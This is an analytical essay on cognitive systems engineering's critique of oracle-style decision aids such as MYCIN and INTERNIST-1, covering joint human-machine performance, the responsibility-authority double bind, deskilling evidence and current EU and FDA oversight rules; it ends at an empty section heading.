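# Cognitive Systems Engineering and the Critique of Oracle-Style Decision Aids

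## Oracle-style aids and joint cognitive systems

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of work in which people and machines together perceive, decide and act. It took shape in the early 1980s among psychologists and engineers, many of whom worked on nuclear power plants, and later spread to cockpits and operating rooms. One of its first targets was the oracle-style aid, a program that takes in data, works out an answer by itself and hands it to a person to accept or reject. David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and others in the school objected that the builders of such a program had designed and tested it alone, although it would be used together with a person. They did not dispute that the program could be right most of the time. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, is a good example of what they had in mind.

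### A consultation with MYCIN

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and, later, on meningitis. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, William van Melle (1978) prints parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man he calls Fred Braun. The program first prompts the doctor for the patient's name, age and sex, and then for any culture that has grown an organism. The doctor enters a blood sample from 20 June 1977. The laboratory cannot yet name the organism but can report that it is rod-shaped and Gram-negative, which is one of two broad classes of bacteria distinguished by a staining test. At question 23, the program prompts for where the organism probably entered the body, and the doctor enters the gut, with a 6 to mark some doubt. In response to further prompts, the doctor enters that the patient has a fever but is not a burn case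 and does not have weak defences against infection.

After more questions, the program prints its diagnosis, bacteria in the blood, and lists four organisms that the treatment should cover. It asks a last round of questions about possible therapies, then prescribes 119 milligrams of gentamicin intravenously every eight hours for ten days, with a note to modify the dose if the kidneys fail.

MYCIN is an expert system, a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules taken from human specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. In his *Foreword* to the MYCIN group's collected work, Allen Newell called the program the "granddaddy of expert systems", although he thought its own laboratory would give that title to DENDRAL, a program for identifying chemical structures.

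Van Melle prints rule 36, under which an organism that is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and grows without oxygen gives suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The builders based these numbers informally on probability theory but did not claim that they were probabilities. When the findings are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's certainty factor by that of its least certain condition. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but gives only 0.8 to growth without oxygen, the certainty of the conclusion drops from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules of this kind.

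The inference engine works backwards through the rules. To identify an organism, it retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about an organism's identity and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition has not been established, establishing it becomes a new goal, and the process repeats with the rules for that goal. The program asks the doctor for a fact only when the rules cannot supply it, and if the doctor does not know, it ignores the rule that needs the fact. The order of the questions therefore follows the program's search, and what the doctor has noticed about Fred Braun enters the reasoning only if a rule calls for it. The doctor can ask why a question matters and see the rule behind it, but the program still determines what is asked next.

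*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside experts then rated all hundred prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. Two of the five specialists each failed once to cover a treatable organism,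 but MYCIN never did.

MYCIN beat the best specialist, who scored 62.5%, by two ratings out of eighty, and the experts disagreed considerably with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while four others added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. So the result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, which was still remarkable for a program in 1979, but hardly the claim that it prescribed better.

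But no doctor with a patient to treat took part in the test. Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with doctors, rather than doctors who had MYCIN with doctors who lacked it, and they said that the program's acceptability and its effect on patient care remained open questions. The test makes sense if one thinks of the program as a stand-in for a human consultant, who would naturally be judged on whether the advice is sound, and MYCIN met that standard. Even so, its builders report in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that it "was never used routinely in patient-care settings". *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), a survey in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found few if any programs with an active role as consultants to physicians.

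### The "Greek Oracle"

Some of the people who built these programs came to blame their design. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model of decision support and that this had helped to keep doctors away. The programs they criticized included INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program for diagnosing diseases across internal medicine, which Randolph Miller had helped to build. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original author, explained the "Greek Oracle" label in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991). The physician goes to the program for advice, answers its questions, and otherwise defers to its style of dialogue and its recommendations. Shortliffe agreed with the criticism. He wrote that the model wasted the physician's skill at observation and gave the physician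 too little say in how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, reports that a consultation with INTERNIST-1 typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type them in and wait while the program worked towards a diagnosis. Meanwhile, the team had realised that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, kept the same medical knowledge but let doctors ask specific questions, such as which diseases most resemble gout or which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus, and get answers in seconds or minutes.

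The failure of these programs to catch on is weaker evidence against the oracle model than it looks, because they also faced practical obstacles. INTERNIST-1 ran on a computing facility at Stanford, and according to Miller nobody could get an account there without the support of a federal research grant. That alone would have kept nearly every practising doctor away, however good the dialogue. Stronger evidence is that two leading teams criticised their own designs, which they had every reason to defend.

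The word "oracle" has another use that is easily confused with this one. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses an "oracle AI", a very capable machine that is allowed only to answer questions so that it has fewer ways to cause harm. The paper is about keeping people safe from the machine, whereas Miller and Masarie asked whether a machine with modest abilities helped the person using it.

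### The person and the machine as one unit

Hollnagel and Woods had already proposed a different way to frame the problem in *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles* (1983). They started by defining a cognitive system, which Woods describes in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify what it does. It is both data-driven and concept-driven, meaning that it responds to incoming signals and also brings its own ideas and expectations to them. The 1983 wording, which John Flach quotes in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), adds that such a system can adapt and can view a problem in more than one way. People obviously fit this definition, and Hollnagel and Woods thought machines might too. MYCIN alone looks like a doubtful case, because it had essentially one way to view a problem.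 A person and a machine working together, "regarded as a whole", definitely fit the definition.

A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine treated as one unit whose performance is judged as a whole. Woods points out that anyone who installs a decision aid creates such a system, intentionally or not. If the aid is a program that gives answers, the person is left to gather the data and catch the bad answers, even if the builder never considered that arrangement. Woods therefore proposes to judge effectiveness by how well the person and machine perform together, which should be better than either could do alone. The usual test, for which he cites the MYCIN study, is whether the machine's solutions are usually correct.

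A decision aid that performs better than another when tested alone can perform worse when tested together with its user, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a doctor working alone picks the right drug in 80 cases out of 100, and program A does so in 90. The doctor cannot tell program A's ten wrong answers from its right ones, so if she relies on it, she is also right in 90 cases. Program B is right in only 85, but ten of its fifteen errors involve infections she treats every week, so she notices and corrects them. If she also accepts all its correct answers, she and program B get 95 cases right.

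A third program might never name a drug and only remind the doctor of organisms that her prescription does not cover. If the reminders correct 12 of her 20 failures and cause no new ones, the pair reaches 92 and beats program A as well. The method that Yu and colleagues used could not have scored this program, because it writes no prescription to rate. Changing the unit of evaluation from the program to the pair therefore reorders the candidates and also admits programs that the older test could not assess.

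The example depends heavily on the proviso about leaving good answers alone, and Woods himself remarked that very little was known about how well people tell a machine's good solutions from its bad ones. The example also bears on a stronger claim, made by Flach and some others in the school, that the important properties of a joint system are emergent and cannot be found by studying its parts, much as a sports team is more than a collection of players. Part of the 95 in the example comes from facts about the parts, since one could list the doctor's strong cases and program B's weak ones without observing the two together. But one can learn whether she will notice the program's errors, with its answer already on the screen, only by watching them work together.

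### Where the school came from

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005), in *Cognitive Engineering*, trace much of the field's early research and funding to that accident. Investigators found that neither the displays and controls nor the team's organisation helped the operators quickly recognise the plant's state and what to do about it. Woods was then a psychologist at the research centre of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, and Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, also came to the subject through reactor control rooms. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, supplied another part of the argument. According to Flach, Rasmussen knew from his work that automatic control systems would eventually meet situations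 their designers had not foreseen, and that the operators would then have to work out what was wrong and improvise.

Aviation was the school's second field site. Gersh and colleagues note that automation on the flight deck had reduced accidents overall, but investigators were tracing more and more of the remaining pilot errors to the use of the complicated automatic systems. Nadine Sarter and Woods studied pilots and their automation, and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, applied the same approach in the operating room. The field's name has caused some confusion. Hollnagel, quoted by Flach, observes that it can mean systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, and he and Woods meant the second.

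In the mid-1980s Gary Klein, an American psychologist with a small research company in Ohio, separately began interviewing fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, about the hardest decisions they could remember. He had expected them to describe comparing options, but they seldom did. Klein described what they do instead in his recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, and with it the cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and a typical course of action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action. If it seems likely to work, the commander orders it; if it has a flaw, the commander repairs it or considers another, stopping at the first that will do. In *Sources of Power* (1998) Klein tells of a lieutenant who had to lift a semi-conscious woman off the struts of a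 road sign. Considering one option at a time rather than comparing them, the lieutenant thought of a harness fastened from the front, then one fastened from behind, then a strap, and imagined how each could injure her or let her fall, before he thought of using the belt that firefighters wear on ladders.

The evidence for Klein's model consists largely of people's recollections of their own thinking, sometimes long afterwards, and they might not remember a quick comparison of options. But if Klein is broadly right, a ranked list of options is poorly suited to an expert under time pressure. It supports a step that the expert mostly skips and does not help with situation assessment, on which everything else depends.

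Both routes led away from an older engineering habit of dividing a job between people and machines according to which does each part better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the classic lists in a 1951 report on air traffic control. According to these lists, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding fast and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. A designer using a "Fitts list" assigns each part of the job to whichever is better at it.

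MYCIN's division of labour, in which the doctor perceives and the program deduces, could almost have come from that list. Woods offers a more mundane explanation for such arrangements. Designers concentrate on the machine's reasoning and leave the user to supply it with data from the world and carry out its decisions. Both approaches treat the job as a set of separable pieces and largely neglect how the person and the machine interact once the work is divided.

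Woods begins by asking where the present work goes wrong. He argues that experts' shortcomings in diagnosis are not enough reason to build a machine that diagnoses. Studies had shown, for example, that operators in emergencies could fix on one assessment of the plant and give up too early on other explanations. Under a Fitts list, diagnosis goes to the machine if it diagnoses better than the operator, but Woods first wants to know whether the machine's answer would widen the operator's search or help end it. He does not conclude that people and machines should share every task. He allows that a machine that duplicates a person's work may be a reasonable remedy for inconsistency or memory lapses, and he accepts fully automating the decision when the workplace is dangerous.

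## The person as a filter for machine answers

In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods analysed a hypothetical computer consultant that works much like MYCIN and leaves the user to act on or override its solution. He left readers to judge how closely real products fitted this description, though he noted that people had built expert systems this way and that commercial pressure favoured more of them. He concluded that a person working with such a machine is unlikely to do better than the machine alone and may well do worse.

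Critics argue that designers leave users to supply the machine with data and carry out its decisions, which makes the user an interface between the machine and its surroundings. Designers then work on the screens and dialogue to make data entry easier and the solutions more acceptable, while the machine still controls the exchange.

Woods cites human factors research, including a report on a steel mill, that found machine control could harm both the user and the performance of the whole system. He also draws on studies by Alty and Coombs (1980) of the advice specialists gave to university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the exchange, asking for particular facts and then announcing a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it. The solution usually worked, but often for a problem that was only similar to the user's real one. In the better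 sessions, the user and adviser worked out together which facts mattered. These studies examined human advisers rather than machines, and the users in the better sessions were also more experienced, which may explain part of the difference.

When doctors declined to use medical programs, the builders tended to treat this as a problem of "user acceptance", separate from the quality of the program. One remedy was to put other useful features, such as standard reports, on the same computer. Another was to let doctors enter facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. Woods objected that both remedies treat the refusal as a fault in the user, when it is very often a symptom of a poor connection between the person and the machine. A doctor who wants to enter a fact that no rule calls for may have noticed something relevant to the case, and it hardly helps her if the program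 stores the fact but ignores it.

### The responsibility-authority double bind

The person is responsible for the outcome, whatever the machine recommends. She can override the machine in principle, but Woods doubted that she can in practice, because she can only accept or reject a finished answer. A person who is responsible for a decision but has no practical power to depart from the machine's answer is in a responsibility-authority double bind.

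A doctor may use a program that is right nine times out of ten. If a patient comes to harm after she follows it, she can at least point to its record, but if she overrode it, she has to explain why she thought she knew better. To avoid that, she may stop overriding the program regardless of what she sees in the patient, and then she no longer filters its answers. Woods also describes the opposite response, in which the user stops filtering by rejecting every answer, perhaps after looking for grounds to call the machine unreliable.

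Referring a patient to a human specialist does not usually create this problem. As Woods points out, the specialist generally takes over the case, so both authority and responsibility pass to the specialist.

He cites reports of the double bind among users of earlier decision aids and in automated steelmaking, but gives no measure of how common it is. Its frequency probably depends a good deal on the employer. A hospital that investigated wrongly accepted answers as strictly as wrongly rejected ones would remove much of the pressure without changing the program.

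Rejecting an answer can also create a lot of work, because the person may have to start over. Woods quotes an account by Finegold (1984) of engineers who design integrated circuits with a layout program. The engineer has to either let the program do the whole job or do it all himself. If the program finishes with five wires unconnected, he is supposed to connect them, but he does not know why it placed the other parts where it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

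### Ranked lists and second opinions

Because these machines were imperfect, they often printed several possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each, which left it unclear what the user should accept. Suppose a program gives indigestion a likelihood of 0.6 and a heart attack 0.3. A sensible doctor rules out the heart attack first, even though it is less likely, because missing it would be far worse. Woods adds other awkward cases, such as a list with several strong candidates or none, or one that keeps changing as new readings come in.

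The numbers can also mislead. According to Woods, the methods behind them usually justified only a ranking, so 0.8 means only "more likely than 0.4". But they look like quantities on the screen, and a user will naturally read 0.8 as twice 0.4. MYCIN's certainty factors are easy to misread in the same way.

A person might filter a machine's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the two answers. Woods calls this pairing of person and machine redundant rather than diverse, by analogy with equipment reliability. Two identical electric pumps are redundant, while an electric pump and a steam-driven one are diverse because a power cut will not stop both. Similarly, a doctor and a program that each diagnose from the same findings form a redundant pairing, whereas a program that checks the doctor's plan for side effects forms a diverse one because it does a different job from hers.

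Redundancy can add surprisingly little accuracy. The invented doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100, and program A is right in 90. If their errors are unrelated, only the program is right in 18 cases, only the doctor is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. If all she knows is that the two answers differ, her best policy is to side with the program, and the pair then gets 90 cases right, the same as the program alone. She improves on that result only if a disagreement leads to something more, such as another test. A test that always settled who was right would bring the pair to 98.

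### The machine's output as evidence

Robert Sorkin and Woods (1985) and Robinson and Sorkin (1985) studied pairings of this kind with signal detection theory, which analyses how well a detector picks out a signal from noise. For example, a monitor might measure the vibration of a pump. A failing pump vibrates more on average than a sound one, but the readings overlap. The monitor's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Its response criterion is the amount of evidence it needs before it reports a fault, here a level of vibration. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also gives more false alarms, and it doesn't change the sensitivity.

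The 1985 models put two detectors in series, an automated monitor followed by a person. When the monitor raises an alarm, the person examines the data, using her own sensitivity and criterion, and confirms or dismisses the fault. Woods reports that the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on the monitor's criterion and on the person's workload and strategy. He also concludes that the monitor's output is better thought of as evidence, or testimony, than as a solution to accept or reject.

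Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy pumps. An alarm is then nine times as likely from a failing pump as from a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. If one pump in a hundred is failing, the odds go from 1:99 to 9:99, or a probability of about 8%. An operator who accepted every alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and one who ignored alarms would lose useful information. Before concluding that a pump is failing, she should demand less evidence of her own when the alarm sounds and more when it does not. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show that the best size of this adjustment depends only on how well the alarm separates faults from non-faults.

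Woods also reports that the value of such evidence falls rapidly if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting a fault, even if it is a sensitive detector. Suppose its designers lower the criterion until it catches 99% of faults. At the same sensitivity, it now gives false alarms for about 41% of sound pumps, and an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by only 2.4. The operator also has about 41 alarms to check per hundred pumps, up from 11. In return, she can be more confident that a pump is sound when there is no alarm. But a designer who looked only at the share of faults caught would see an improvement and miss the effect on the operator's job.

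Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the best that a person and a yes-or-no alarm can do together. If each has a sensitivity of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine gave its full reading instead of a verdict, the pair could reach √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so reducing the reading to a verdict loses some of the evidence. If the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches at most about 2.06. These limits assume that the person and the machine have independent information and that the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight. In most of the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, however, people adjusted too little. When the machine is much better than the person, giving it too little weight makes the pair perform worse than the machine alone.

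### When filtering helps

For a machine that gives answers, simple arithmetic shows how good the filter has to be. The formula and the figures are illustrative and do not come from Woods or Sorkin. Let p be the chance that the machine is right, a the chance that the person accepts a right answer, r the chance that she rejects a wrong one, and c the chance that her own answer is right after a rejection. The pair can end up right because she accepts a right answer, because she rejects a right answer but finds it again herself, or because she rejects a wrong answer and finds the right one. Joint accuracy is therefore

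pa + p(1 − a)c + (1 − p)rc.

Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time. The person accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones, and when she rejects an answer, her own is right 60% of the time. Their joint accuracy is 0.810 + 0.054 + 0.030 = 0.894. Although she catches half of the machine's errors, the pair is slightly less accurate than the machine alone (0.900).

Filtering helps when the errors she repairs outnumber the right answers she spoils, that is, when

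(1 − p)rc > p(1 − a)(1 − c).

Here she repairs 3.0 cases in a hundred and spoils 3.6. Dividing through gives a more useful form of the condition:

r / (1 − a) > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − c) / c].

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one, which measures how informative her rejections are. With p = 0.90 and c = 0.60, the right side is 9 × 0.667 = 6. Her ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, slightly below the 6 she needs. The two sides would be equal if she rejected 60% of the wrong answers, or if she accepted about 92% of the right ones.

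A person who accepts every machine answer scores exactly p, the machine's own accuracy. The doctor in the double bind who never overrides her program may be making a reasonable choice, because she is poor at telling its errors from its correct answers, but then the patient gains nothing from her review.

The formula may overstate joint accuracy because it uses the same c for every case, and the cases the machine gets wrong may well be the harder ones. If she finds the right answer in only 40% of those, joint accuracy drops to 0.884. The formula also treats c as depending only on the person, although the machine's proposal might influence what she thinks of next, as in later experiments where a machine's proposal misled people.

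### Loss of skill

Both r and c depend on expertise, and Woods asked how the user of a machine expert would acquire or keep it. People learn to diagnose by doing it, so if the machine does most of the diagnosis, the person may gradually lose the skill she needs to catch its mistakes.

Forty years later, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of something like this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The aid they studied marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each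 centre's first hundred examinations so that doctors could get used to the aid.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In examinations done without the aid, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

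With the aid switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%. Comparing aided and unaided examinations in those months would suggest that the aid raised detection by about three percentage points, but both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of these aids could likewise have come from worse performance in the unaided group. Their own data do not show that the aid left patients worse off, because the adjusted difference between aided examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not statistically significant.

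The study was observational and had no comparison group of similar centres working without the aid over the same months. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could account for part of the fall. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had initially been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura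 and colleagues, interprets that study as reassuring.

Even if the aid did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor with 28 years of practice probably does not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. She might search less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. Lost attention may be easier to recover than lost skill. The study measured how well doctors worked without the aid and did not test whether they became worse at dismissing its false marks, so it bears on c in the formula more than on r.

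### The filter in current rules

Regulators now rely on the filtering role that Woods criticised. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026, will require providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to stop the system, understand its limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation.

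This gives the overseer formal authority, which addresses half of the double bind. Whether she can use it in practice depends on her time, her employer and what happens to her after a mistaken override. The article also calls for providers to help her "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may help, but Article 14 does not specify how many wrong answers she should catch or how many right ones she may override.

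For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, the article goes further and forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two checkers are a redundant pairing in Woods's sense, and the second adds little if both mistake the same lookalike for the right person.

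In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that exempts some programs for health professionals. The consultancy Innolitics transcribes the current version, dated 29 January, in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). An exempt program must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out polyp detectors like the one used in Poland. It must also let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the program's advice. The FDA therefore recommends describing the underlying data and the results of validation studies, and showing which patient information is missing or unknown.

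The FDA does not exempt programs for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for such a review. This is a sensible concession to Woods's argument, and the same rule should arguably apply to programs used in any clinic where doctors are always short of time. In its guidance, the FDA says that some developers may need usability tests, but it does not generally ask developers to show that doctors catch the program's errors.

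The 2026 revision also moves the FDA's policy slightly closer to accepting oracle-style aids. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the 2022 guidance required an exempt program to offer a list of options. The FDA still interprets the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the requirement where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, as MYCIN did. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. The list requirement was a weak safeguard anyway, because a doctor can accept the first item on a ranked list as readily as a single answer.

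### Where errors are easy to recognise

Designers of answer-giving machines can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a filter is enough for many tasks. If a program proposes a meeting time that clashes with another appointment, the user sees the clash and picks another time. When a user accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, joint accuracy is p + (1 − p)c, which is 0.96 with the earlier figures and can never be lower than the machine's own accuracy. Woods's point was that little was known about how well people filter, so they may do it very well on some tasks.

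But recognising an error does not correct it. The circuit designer could see the five loose wires and still had to start again. Some errors also give the person nothing to check. An endoscopist can look closely at a false mark and quickly dismiss it, but a growth that the aid misses produces no mark, so the patient depends on the doctor's own search to find it.

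## Decision aids as prostheses and as instruments

The designer of an oracle-style aid supplies a finished answer, as though the user could not work one out, but relies on her to notice when it is wrong, which often takes much the same skill. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, traced this problem to what designers think an aid is for, and Woods and Emilie Roth, a psychologist at Westinghouse, returned to the point in 1988. They contrasted a prosthesis, designed to replace a capability that the designer assumes the person lacks, with an instrument, designed as a resource for a competent person who stays in charge of solving the problem. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, posed a similar choice in a 1987 paper on aids for industrial process plants, whose title ends "prostheses or tools?"

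### What each conception assumes

A designer who builds a decision aid as a prosthesis assumes that the user cannot solve the problem, or cannot solve it well enough. Woods calls this an assumption of essential user incompetence and considers it "almost always unwarranted". He thinks it follows from how builders measure success. If a program counts as good when it is right more often than its expected users, its builder will naturally come to see them as a weaker version of the program. Woods wanted designers to compare the kinds of knowledge that the person and the machine have, rather than the amounts. A repair program may cover hundreds of rare faults that a technician has never met, while the technician knows that somebody dropped this unit last week. Each is a partial expert, and someone has to combine what they know.

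The conceptions also differ over who controls the exchange. Woods gives two definitions of a consultant. In the first, a consultant is called in to solve a problem beyond the skill of the person who has it. A designer who accepts this definition has to build a better problem solver and then persuade people to call on it. In the second, the consultant is a source of information for a person who remains in charge, and "functions more as a staff member". A machine of this kind has to be able to tell the user what would happen if she carried out her own plan, what side effects it would have, and what has to be true before it can work. A doctor who already has a drug in mind for Fred Braun needs this kind of information, which a different prescription with reasons attached doesn't supply.

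Prostheses and instruments differ most in how they prepare the user for unexpected events. A designer can provide only for events he has thought of, and with either kind of aid the user has to deal with the rest. The designer of a prosthesis gave her the job of following instructions because he assumed she could not do more, whereas the designer of an instrument expected her to handle such events and kept her involved in the problem up to that point.

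### Technicians directed by an expert system

Roth and colleagues studied how people work with a prosthesis by observing technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed the tests, and the technician's role was to carry them out and enter the results, much as a doctor did for MYCIN.

This division of labour proved inadequate. The technicians ran into situations outside the program's competence and special conditions its instructions did not allow for. Some instructions were too vague to carry out as written. The technicians also had to find and undo mistakes. Doing all this required considerable knowledge of the equipment and an active part in the diagnosis, which the design had not given them.

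A technician cannot simply follow the program's instructions. Suppose the program instructs the technician to measure the voltage at a connector, but does not specify which pins to touch or whether the motor should be running. The technician touches the wrong pin and enters zero. The program then starts checking for a failed power supply, and every later instruction is sensible given that false reading. A technician who is thinking about the fault sees that an indicator lamp on the same circuit is lit, concludes that power must be getting through, and measures again. One who is only following instructions has no reason to measure again, and may replace a working power supply.

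Observing people use one expert system cannot show that a different design would have served them better, but it does undermine the idea that following a machine's directions takes little skill. A better program would solve some of the problems more fully than others. More knowledge would reduce the number of situations outside its competence, and clearer writing would help with the vague instructions. However, the program has no information about a slip of the hand or an odd condition on the workbench unless somebody notices it and enters it. A camera or extra sensors could detect some of these problems, but the technician would still have to notice the rest.

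### Four hard cases

Most everyday aids are partly prostheses and partly instruments. Suppose a nurse uses a calculator to work out a dose of 1.5 milligrams per kilogram for a patient who weighs 68 kilograms, and gets 102 milligrams. The calculator is a prosthesis for the arithmetic, because it replaces a capability she may well lack, since many people cannot reliably do such sums in their heads. But it is an instrument for the treatment, because she chose the sum and can judge the result. If she types 680 by mistake and gets 1,020 milligrams, she can reject the answer because she knows that doses of this drug are usually around 100 milligrams.

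Choosing an antibiotic is harder to separate from the rest of a doctor's work than multiplying two numbers is. The product of 1.5 and 68 depends only on those numbers, but the right antibiotic may depend on something the doctor has noticed that no rule covers. A defender of MYCIN could argue that it too was an instrument because the doctor remained in charge of the rest of the patient's care, but this difference would remain. A designer can therefore replace a capability outright with little harm when the task needs only inputs that the user can state completely and when she can roughly check the result.

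A landing checklist assumes that the pilot knows how to lower the wheels but might forget to. The pilot decides what to do if an item doesn't make sense that day. But an airline could make the checklist more like a prosthesis by punishing any departure from it. The user's control therefore depends partly on her employer, as it does in the double bind.

Satellite navigation is harder to classify, because it copes with some surprises by itself. If the driver misses a turning, the device works out a new route from where she is, which is an improvement on a program that can go on reasoning from a false reading. It can do this because its designers foresaw missed turnings and gave it a way to detect them. They may not have provided for a flooded road, and then the driver has to find her own way. A taxi driver who knows the town and glances at the screen for traffic will manage easily, but a visitor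 who has followed spoken directions for half an hour may not know which way she is facing.

A chatbot can serve as either a prosthesis or an instrument. If a doctor describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, she gets a finished answer. If she instead enters her own diagnosis and asks for the best objections to it, she gets material for her own reasoning and remains the one solving the problem. In both cases she decides what to ask and when to stop, whereas MYCIN's designers gave that control to the program. A chatbot can therefore act as an oracle without controlling the conversation, so designers need to consider the user's control and the finished answer separately. The order of requests also matters, because if she first asks for a diagnosis and adopts it, the objections she then requests concern the machine's idea rather than one she reached independently.

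A user can also be competent without being in control. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT about software agents in 1997. Maes wanted an agent that "can take initiative because it knows what your interests are", whereas Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control what their software did. Someone could want an agent like Maes's to act first for a user who is entirely competent but short of time.

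### Design or use

These cases suggest an objection. If the same chatbot can be an oracle one minute and a critic the next, then "prosthesis" and "instrument" seem to describe ways of using a decision aid rather than kinds of aid a designer can build.

The objection is right about chatbots and largely right about paper checklists. It is weaker for the programs that Roth and Woods were writing about, because those programs allowed far fewer uses. A doctor could not turn INTERNIST-1 into Quick Medical Reference by deciding to use it differently; its builders had to write a new program. Carl Langlotz and Shortliffe, whose work Woods cites, adapted a consultation program to criticise the doctor's own plans. In both cases the designers decided what the user could ask for.

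Even where both uses are possible, design affects which one is easier. A screen that opens with a recommended diagnosis prompts the doctor to accept or reject it, while one that opens with an empty box for her own diagnosis requires her to think of one. She can get around either design, by ignoring the recommendation or typing the first thing that occurs to her, but most users in a hurry probably won't. The two conceptions are therefore more accurately treated as descriptions of what a design makes easy, and researchers need to observe what people do with it.

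### Users who lack the capability

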